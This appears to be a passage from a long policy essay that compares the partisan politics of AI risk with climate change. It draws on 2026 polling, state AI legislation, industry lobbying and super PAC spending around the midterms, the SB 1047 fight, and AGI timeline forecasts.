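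Republicans were divided over AI risk. Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted Congress to act. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, appeared at the same conference as Bernie Sanders, and both argued that going ahead with AI without a plan was too dangerous. Bannon complained that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, treat anyone who disagrees as a supporter of China. Cruz's position was more complicated. He told a hearing that anyone about to destroy the world should just not do it, but he was arguing against the companies' suggestion to relax antitrust rules.

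On September 29, two weeks after the posts, Trump and several of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that the accord calls for internal and external reviews. Trump would have had little reason to ask for these reviews if he really thought the danger was imaginary.

Trump's posts were certainly an elite cue, but the cue may not last. Republican voters heard one message in mid-September and a rather different one at the end of the month, and Bannon and Hawley contradicted the first. If backlash against Democratic politicians caused the climate split, as Merkley and Stecula argue, AI may be less likely to divide the public by party, because so far the most prominent warnings have come from executives and researchers. But Republicans also heard conflicting cues about climate for some time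 before most of their politicians settled on one side.

Trump has offered his supporters another way to side with him, by accepting that AI is dangerous and leaving it to him. He wrote that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. Voters divide sharply when a question is about politicians. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 73 percent of Democrats but 8 percent of Republicans said that Kamala Harris would do better than Trump on AI regulation. The researchers found this 65-point gap encouraging because the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were about ten points wider.

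### Republican voters after the posts

The polling company Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15, while Trump was posting. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and keeping the lead was especially important to Trump's voters.

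That many people could not see such a possibility unless a good number of Republicans did. If Democrats and Democratic leaners make up half of adults, and four in five of them believe it, then almost half of everyone else must believe it too. This calculation is rough, and it doesn't rule out that a small party gap has become a moderate one since 2023.

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, ten days after the posts. The Los Angeles Times reported that majorities of both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more on the pace of development, which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought was too fast. Republicans were also more likely to call economic growth and competition with China highly important.

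| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten human existence | July 2023 | about 75% | about 75% | Axios |
| A careful approach is better than racing to be first | June 2024 | 75% | 75% | TIME |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Late 2024 | 56% | 45% | Rutgers University |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | August 2026 | 44% | 56% | Rutgers University |
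| Want AI strictly regulated | August 2026 | 62% | 57% | Rutgers University |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Pointer |

The parties are closer on whether AI is dangerous and needs rules than on whether to slow it down. Republicans who worry about AI may also worry that China will overtake the United States, and when asked about slowing AI down, they have to choose between the two concerns. This makes it harder to win Republican support for a pause than for safety rules that don't obviously help a rival.

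A CNBC poll from October supports the same conclusion. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports that nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause. Even the more popular option included Congress working on regulations, which is not what Johnson wanted. MAGA supporters are the Republicans most likely to follow Trump, so other Republicans may well be more open to a pause.

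These polls don't establish whether the posts changed anyone's mind, because none of them asked Republicans the same question before and after September 14. Rutgers did ask its question twice, but the second time was a month before the posts. Its results show that Republicans had been growing more comfortable with AI for some time, so if they are less worried in 2027, the word "hoax" may not explain all of the decline.

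### A faster start than climate

The partisan gap on climate took longer to reach 22 points than the gap on AI did. On Gallup's question about whether the effects of warming have begun, the gap was 1 point in 1997 and 35 points in 2008. If it grew steadily between those polls, it passed 22 points in about 2004. On the same assumption, the gap in worrying a great deal about warming also passed 22 points in about 2004, and the gap over the cause of warming did so in about 2002. These dates are 14 to 16 years after Hansen's testimony, while AP-NORC found its 22-point gap less than four years after the release of ChatGPT.

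The result depends partly on the starting point. If we count instead from the last poll in which the parties agreed, climate took about seven years to reach this gap (1997 to 2004), and AI took a little over two (June 2024 to September 2026). On either count, AI reached it about three or four times as fast.

The comparison is only a rough one because the questions differ. Gallup asked about facts, while AP-NORC asked whether a technology was advancing too quickly, which is closer to a question about policy. On regulation itself, by contrast, the partisan gap is larger for climate than for AI. In 2026 the parties were 56 points apart on whether the federal government should do more about climate, and 5 points apart in August on whether to regulate AI strictly. American voters have also sorted themselves by party on many other subjects since the 1990s, so a new issue now emerges in a more divided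 country.

Most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, which is some comfort to campaigners. But in 2001 a similar share of Republicans blamed human activity for global warming, and that share has since fallen by almost half.

### What makes an AI bill partisan

Legislators sometimes agree on a bill even when their parties disagree about the subject. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined how American state legislatures handled AI from 2019 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. They invited all 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices responded. Of these, 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (70 percent) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal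 government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

These figures are rough because the response rate was only about 2 percent. Still, they suggest that legislators in 2022, like the public in 2026, disagreed more about the remedy than about the problem.

Jacobson and her colleagues also studied the testimony and voting records for four sets of bills that became law. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents denied it. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, but kept one to open its workings to public inspection. The legislature passed this version unanimously. The sponsor had help from the trade association of bail insurers, whose business the software threatened.

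In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants, and a group of Republicans voted against it. A 2021 Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, some of its Republican opponents voted for a bill restricting police and school use of facial recognition. Six academics had testified for that bill, and no united industry opposed it.

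The researchers identify four "partisan triggers" in these cases: how a bill's supporters define the problem, how strong a remedy they choose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area they connect it to. They call the deliberate choice of a less divisive area "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, for example, supporters of the facial recognition bill combined policing with education, which helped them avoid the usual party fight over crime.

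Legislators found it easier to agree on new problems than on old disputes about race or policing, and AI escaping human control is a new problem that isn't tied to either party. But a limit on computing power or a pause in training could cost companies billions, whereas a disclosure rule for job interviews costs little. The researchers warn that early agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept the rules to head off stronger ones and Democrats accept them as a first step toward stronger ones. The study covers only bills that became law, so it can't measure how often party conflict killed a bill, and none of those laws was about catastrophe.

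Researchers found signs of a split among the public as early as 2023. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose economically from AI. Using latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers, they found four groups with different beliefs. A significant portion of respondents expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers, and they preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt.

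The groups already lined up with party preferences. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports the researchers' concern that politicians could easily exploit this. Their paper appeared in 2026, but the interviews date from November 2023, according to Caltech, where the project began, so Trump's second term cannot have caused the pattern. The pattern concerns jobs and prices, on which the parties have long-standing positions. In July 2023, by contrast, three in four voters of each party agreed that AI might threaten humanity. Campaigners who talk about unemployment to make AI risk more concrete may therefore be moving to a subject on which the parties disagree more easily.

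### The 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 elections, neither party had much of an advantage on AI. The Washington Times reported a March poll in which voters trusted neither party to handle it adequately. In September, AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

Candidates mostly argued about data centers. Trump promoted them, many Democrats campaigned against them, and some Republicans backed away from Trump's position as the election approached. Democrats won control of Congress. Opponents of data centers also won 40 of 41 local votes, though the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. The institute favors light regulation, but these are fair reasons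 not to count the wins as 40 separate rejections of data centers from across the country.

Many voters apparently cared about data centers, but few seem to have chosen candidates mainly because of AI. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote. In a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, however, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the same respondents named AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. The CBS and Cygnal results are compatible if Cygnal's respondents had to pick one issue, because a voter could consider data centers a major factor and still pick another issue as the most important.

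Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports why three survey researchers expect AI to matter more in the future.

In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't prove that the issue won Democrats votes, since some people may have turned against data centers because they already disliked Trump.

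Most of the opposition had little to do with AI risk. Asked for reasons, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other effects on quality of life, and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Another 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale. At the webinar Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

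The midterms give Democrats a reason to claim the issue. Sanders has already used the local results to argue for a national ban on new data centers. If the new Congress passes AI bills and Trump opposes them, Republican voters will see AI regulation as a direct fight between the parties, much as they saw climate policy during Clinton's 1997 campaign and the 2009 debate over Waxman-Markey.

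## Industry campaigns against climate policy and AI regulation

One commenter in the 2020 LessWrong thread expected AI companies to fight any attempt to slow them down, as fossil fuel companies had fought climate policy. AI companies and their investors have since opposed a major state bill and campaigned in a national election. Researchers have documented the fossil fuel companies' campaign in detail, though they disagree about how much it mattered.

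### What Exxon's scientists knew

Exxon began its own research on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s, around the time of the Charney report. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) collected every known temperature projection the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and in journals, and compared them with observed temperatures. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. They averaged about 0.2°C of warming per decade. The researchers also scored each projection on a scale where 100 percent is a perfect match. Exxon's projections averaged 72 percent, and the scenarios James Hansen presented to the Senate in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

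Exxon's scientists published many of these projections, however, and took some from other people's models, so the company knew roughly what everyone in the field knew. The more damaging evidence is about what it told the public. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80 percent of the company's internal documents and scientific papers acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused, while 12 percent of its paid editorials in the New York Times did so and 81 percent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that Mobil had bought most of those editorials before the two companies merged in 1999, and that the study was therefore comparing one company's scientists with another's advertising. Supran and Oreskes then analyzed the companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public.

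### How the counter-campaign worked

Oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony. In 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers drafted a primer on climate science, in which they wrote that the basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied" and that the theories of contrarian scientists were unconvincing. The coalition cut the section on contrarians before circulating the primer, and kept telling politicians and journalists that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. This is a clear case of manufactured doubt, because the draft shows what the coalition's experts believed at the time.

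After negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, brought together a group that included people from Exxon and Chevron. Their April 1998 plan said victory would come when average citizens recognized "uncertainties in climate science" and that recognition became conventional wisdom. The group proposed to recruit scientists new to the public debate and train them to talk to the press. The New York Times exposed the plan within weeks, so it is better evidence of what the group wanted than of what the industry then did.

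Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave politicians similar advice in a 2002 memo. He told Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the center of the debate, because voters thought there was no scientific consensus and would change their views if they learned otherwise. Luntz was working for a party rather than an oil company, so his memo shows how an argument that industry had developed could become a party's position, and so an elite cue for its voters. In 2019 Luntz told a Senate committee that he had been wrong.

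Spending on campaigns against climate policy is hard to measure. Robert Brulle, who worked with Carmichael on the study of public concern, added up the income of 91 American think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups that had opposed climate policy. Between 2003 and 2010 they took in a little over $900 million a year. This was their total income, though newspapers reported it as the amount spent on fighting climate action. Many of the organizations worked mainly on other subjects, such as taxes or health care, and Brulle could not isolate the share that went to climate.

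He later counted about $2 billion spent on lobbying over climate bills in Congress from 2000 to 2016, roughly 4 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. That total also includes spending in support of climate bills, since some of the electricity companies had helped design the 2009 cap-and-trade bill and lobbied for it.

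Industry groups also tried to influence politicians directly. In 2001 a State Department official, Paula Dobriansky, met the Global Climate Coalition with prepared notes that credited it with influencing President Bush's decision to reject Kyoto. The notes may overstate its influence, since officials often flatter lobbyists. The coalition closed the next year, saying it had served its purpose. From 2008, Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group co-founded by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, asked candidates to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue. Hundreds of officeholders had signed by 2013. Republicans who feared losing a primary, as Bob Inglis did in 2010, had an obvious reason to sign.

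In a 2016 study, the sociologist Justin Farrell tested whether corporate money changed what groups opposing climate policy wrote. He used software to identify themes in more than 40,000 texts that 164 organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. Groups funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations were more likely to write polarizing texts, and their themes diverged from those of other groups over time. One such theme was that carbon dioxide is good for the planet. These results are consistent with the funding having made the groups' language more divisive, but donors may also have picked groups that were already heading in that direction. Farrell also did not measure what voters came to believe.

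### Industry deception and the cost of energy

*Merchants of Certainty*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that advocates have blamed the industry for a failure of climate policy that had a simpler cause, the world's dependence on fossil fuels. Earlier environmental treaties dealt with fairly small quantities of chemicals that manufacturers could often replace. Fossil fuels supplied about 90 percent of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87 percent. Most people tell pollsters that they accept climate science and want action, but they are not willing to pay much for it. On this account, denial was a secondary problem, and the mistake was to expect diplomats to overcome these obstacles with scientific evidence.

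The Asterisk essay also blames advocates for how they responded to manufactured doubt. In 2010, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway published *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of how industries from tobacco to oil had used scientific uncertainty to avoid regulation. Two years later, scientists and advocates met in La Jolla, California, to discuss lawsuits like those against tobacco companies. The essay argues that advocates then began to describe uncertain risks as present certainties. In 2018, for example, the Guardian reported that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. The underlying IPCC report had given 2030 as the approximate deadline for meeting one temperature target.

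There is good evidence that people are reluctant to pay for climate policy. In an AP-NORC poll from late 2018, 57 percent of Americans would accept an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but about seven in ten opposed an extra $10. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax by 59 to 41 percent in 2016, when oil companies spent little on the race, and a carbon fee by 57 to 43 percent in 2018, when oil companies spent about $30 million against it. The comparison is loose because the two proposals would have used the revenue differently, but voters evidently didn't need a large industry campaign to reject carbon pricing.

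Cost explains less of the American party split. Energy is expensive for voters of both parties, and for people in the other rich countries, where Hornsey and his colleagues mostly found a weaker link between conservatism and climate skepticism. Someone can also think a carbon tax costs too much without denying that the planet has warmed, so reluctance to pay doesn't fully explain why many Republicans dispute the facts of climate change.

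The timing also fits poorly with a simple story of industry deception. In 1997, eight years after the Global Climate Coalition began its work, Gallup still found Republicans and Democrats in agreement. Republican voters seem to have adopted the doubt mainly after their politicians did, so the counter-campaign probably did more to influence politicians and supply them with arguments than to persuade the public directly. The cost of replacing fossil fuels would have made climate policy difficult anyway, which gave politicians a reason to want those arguments.

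### Baum's forecast

In 2018, before AI companies faced any serious limit on their work, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published two papers on whether they would copy the tobacco and oil industries by engaging in "politicized skepticism" about superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He used the term to mean expressing doubt in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better.

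Baum did not think such a campaign had begun. Nobody was buying advertisements to cast doubt on superintelligence, and a survey of 45 projects to build general AI had found only two that dismissed the risk. But industries had generally manufactured doubt only when their profits were at stake, and nobody yet knew how profitable general AI would be. If it made money, he expected companies to have a strong motive to cast doubt on the risk, whatever their researchers thought. ExxonMobil, for example, had campaigned against climate science that its own scientists accepted.

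He also gave reasons to expect the doubt to be unusually effective. Many of the people who know most about AI earn their living by building it, a conflict of interest like that of tobacco growers researching cancer. Many computer scientists were already sincerely skeptical because earlier predictions about AI had failed, so companies could draw on skeptics they didn't have to pay. Basic physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, but no comparable theory predicts what a superintelligent system would do, and proof might come too late. Finally, companies such as Facebook and Google control much of what people read.

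In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum advised acting before such campaigns began. The paper describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They acknowledged the correction but still mentioned the chemicals when explaining the fire. Because false beliefs are so hard to remove, Baum wanted experts to reach celebrities, journalists and other prominent people first. He also suggested approaching AI companies before they had settled on a policy.

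He admitted that few researchers had studied how to prevent misinformation, so this part of his advice was speculative. His definition of misinformation also includes claims that experts still dispute and that later turn out to be wrong. A prediction of disaster could be such a claim, so an effort to shape the public's beliefs in advance could just as easily entrench a mistake.

### The fight over SB 1047

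The first big test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill.

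OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Much of the opposition's case was about innovation, open-source software and leaving the matter to Congress, but some of it was misleading. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, another startup investor, warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. The criminal penalty in the draft was for deliberately lying to the state, and legislators later removed it.

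Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed such regulation on an illusion of existential risk that a few "delusional think-tanks" had spread, and said the great majority of researchers dismissed it. But in Katja Grace's survey, published that January, more than a third of respondents had put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Still, LeCun had been saying this for years, and he seems to have meant it. Baum had expected skeptics like him, whose honest opinions happen to suit their employers.

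Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom and Wiener are both Democrats, as were several members of Congress who had asked for the veto, so the fight politicized AI without splitting people along party lines.

SB 1047 is also a small test of whether working quietly avoids a counter-campaign. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill and many of its prominent supporters were experts, but no mass movement backed them. Companies fought it anyway because of what it would require of them, as the threatened-industry model in the LessWrong thread predicted.

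### The super PACs

In August 2025, some of the same investors set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on election filings, describes the group's main goal as a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. The group copied the design of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans.

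Most of Leading the Future's money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. In its first federal filing, which covered August to December 2025, the group reported receiving $50.3 million and spending $11 million.

Opponents of this effort founded a rival network, Public First, a few months later. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Climate campaigners never had an ally quite like this among the big oil companies. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, according to an NPR report on WYSU's website (2026).

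| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Money the network announced | over $140 million | $80 million |
| Midterm spending it claims | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Spending on federal candidates, from filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Candidates backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

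The announced sums come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The claimed spending and the election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The claimed spending is much higher than the spending reported in the filings, probably in part because the filings leave out state races, staff costs and nonprofits' issue advertising. Outsiders can't check how much of the difference these omissions explain.

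According to the filings, the side that wants light regulation outspent the other side by about 1.4 to 1. Brulle's ratio for climate was ten to one, so supporters of AI regulation look less outmatched than supporters of climate policy were. The comparison is rough, because Brulle counted spending on lobbying Congress, while these filings cover election expenses.

They are also less open about their donors. Anthropic specified that its $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. But Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the nonprofit had given about $15 million to the network's Democratic super PAC by the end of September, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* page lists about $8 million more for the Republican one. If the nonprofit respected Anthropic's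 condition, that money, about $23 million in total, came from donors whose names the public doesn't know.

Many of the known donors work at Anthropic. Transformer lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and almost as much from Peter Lofgren, one of his employees. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with secret donors, but most of its election spending comes from donors who are publicly known.

### What the money achieved

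Both networks spent most heavily on the same Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, lost that race in June. According to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, Leading the Future's side spent $8.2 million opposing him and Public First's side spent $15 million supporting him.

Leading the Future could claim this result as a victory, though its opponents spent nearly twice as much and nobody can know how Bores would have done without either side's spending. Its advertisements criticized him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to immigration authorities. That was a good way to reach Democratic voters in Manhattan, and it avoided the question of whether they wanted AI regulated.

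Leading the Future lost some support over the race. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among its named funders, said in October that he would not give again.

The networks then mostly stayed out of the close contests in November. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million of spending by the two networks in the primaries. A few days before the election, he found that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. One campaign finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked what they were building.

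Leading the Future's win rate is misleading because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes giving to near-certain winners as a way to buy loyalty and improve a group's record.

Results in the competitive races were mixed:

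- In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent about $5 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. About half came from a late addition to the network, which by Transformer's count spent on nobody else. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.
- In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe Evans. He lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law.
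- In Alabama, Public First spent almost $1 million to help a Republican, Rhett Marques, in his primary, and he lost in November.
- In Florida, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary, beat a Republican whom Public First had supported.

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favoring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. White similarly found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, after the groups spent $74.7 million on them. But about $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Democrats also did well almost everywhere, which probably explains several of these results better than AI money does.

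A candidate who benefits from the money may not vote as the donors hope. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. But the network doesn't need to win every vote, because it is much easier to stop a bill in the Senate than to pass one. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes there.

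Industry money seems to have worked better in California's legislative races. The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026) reports that a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google spent $17 million on them. Meta alone funded a second committee, which spent $2.6 million on five Democrats it considered friendly to technology, and at least three of them won. In one primary, outside groups whose main donors included Meta and Google spent $9.2 million to help a moderate Democrat against Ada Briceño, a labor leader. Two card casinos spent $500,000 to support Briceño, who lost.

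Not all technology money in California is spent against AI rules. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded many of the same kind of candidates, wants the state to stop building data centers until it regulates AI, and he paid for a super PAC that helped Rutinel in Colorado. Spending can also backfire. In a district north of San Francisco, Larsen's group opposed Jackie Elward, who wanted a moratorium on anything related to AI. She was ahead a week after the election, and a local political scientist thought the spending had made her better known. Still, states have passed AI laws while Congress has not agreed on a framework, so seats in Sacramento may matter more to Meta than a few in Washington.

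The AI networks have not tied themselves to one party as the oil industry did. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. Public First supported mostly Democrats but also spent several million dollars on Republicans. The donors' other gifts are more partisan. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans' $50 million also went mostly to Republican campaigns. If the industry concludes that only one party will protect it, its super PACs may stop supporting both.

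### When the companies themselves give the warning

Baum was right that companies would have the money and the motive to fight regulation, but less accurate about how they would do it. Leading the Future and Meta's committees concentrated on electing friendly candidates and do not seem to have tried hard to persuade voters that superintelligence is impossible or safe. The louder denials have come from politicians, above all Trump, and from individual investors and researchers. The Global Climate Coalition privately accepted in its primer a danger that it publicly denied, but no equivalent document from an AI company has come to light.

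Several leading AI companies instead warn of the dangers of AI themselves. Baum had mentioned in passing that a company might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise that they care about nature.

Critics accuse AI companies of warning about risk out of self-interest. Some call the warnings marketing, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the investor Steve Eisman as saying that AI executives are trying to "manufacture a crisis". Others think the companies want rules that would keep out competitors. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen compared AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere Baptists campaigned for it. David Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic in 2025, and Citation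 Needed's *Public First* notes similar suspicions about the company's political spending.

The warnings have worked badly as marketing to the public. In the September poll that Wilkins describes, 62 percent of Americans said they would stop if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. In the NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The warnings are only one reason for these views, and investors may react differently from voters. But a company seeking popularity would have had good reason to change its message by now.

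SB 1047 is one test of Andreessen's theory. The bill exempted models that were cheap to train, so it would not have kept small startups out of the business, and large developers would have borne most of the cost. Most of the large developers opposed it, including two whose leaders had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

| Company | 2023 extinction statement | SB 1047 | Election money, 2025–26 |
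|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed | Opposed | Its president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future |
| Google | The head of Google DeepMind signed | Opposed | Co-funded the $17 million California committee |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei signed | Cautiously favorable after amendments | Gave $20 million to Public First Action, not for federal elections |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist dismissed the risk | Opposed | Co-funded the California committee and ran its own |

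OpenAI's lobbying has often conflicted with its public statements. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. When the company opposed SB 1047, it said it preferred federal rules, and two former employees wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be "disastrous". Altman may have changed his mind about licensing, and Brockman's donations were his own. Still, this record seems to fit Baum's comparison with polluters better than Andreessen's comparison with bootleggers, who would have wanted the law to pass.

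Anthropic has been more consistent. Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the company endorsed a milder successor to SB 1047 that California adopted that year. But it also helped weaken SB 1047 by asking legislators to remove the state's power to penalize companies before harm occurred. Anthropic may also benefit from rules that require what it already does. Its warnings may still be true, and Hinton and Bengio, who don't work for an AI company, give similar ones.

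Oil companies had to dispute the findings of outside scientists, which took decades of effort and left a written record. Opponents of AI regulation can instead question the motives of the people giving the warning, and AI companies have made this easy. Anyone who wants to dismiss Altman's signature on the extinction statement can point out that OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against Alex Bores.

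## Where AI differs from climate change

AI companies warn about their own product, which climate campaigners never had to deal with, but other differences matter more to anyone deciding whether to publicize AI risk. MIRI set climate change aside in 2013 because AGI seemed far more dangerous, especially to policy-makers themselves. Campaigners also have to consider how much time is left, what evidence exists, what to ask for, what it would cost and who would have to agree.

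### How long a campaign has

If building support in both parties takes ten to twenty years, an effort that began in November 2026 would succeed between 2036 and 2046. The history of climate policy suggests that this isn't too pessimistic. By the dates in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, 18 years passed between the first World Climate Conference and the Kyoto Protocol, and another 18 before the Paris Agreement. Britain passed the Climate Change Act twenty years after Thatcher's speech, although the public campaign for the act lasted only three years.

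Whether that is soon enough depends on the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

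The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus fall between the two groups, with a median date of 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

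| Forecast | Date | Years from late 2026 | Time for a 10-year effort? | Time for a 20-year effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts' median | 2050 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters' median | 2047 | 21 | Yes | Barely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts' 25 percent date | 2039 | 13 | Yes | No |
| Metaculus median | 2033 | 7 | No | No |
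| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | about 1 | No | No |

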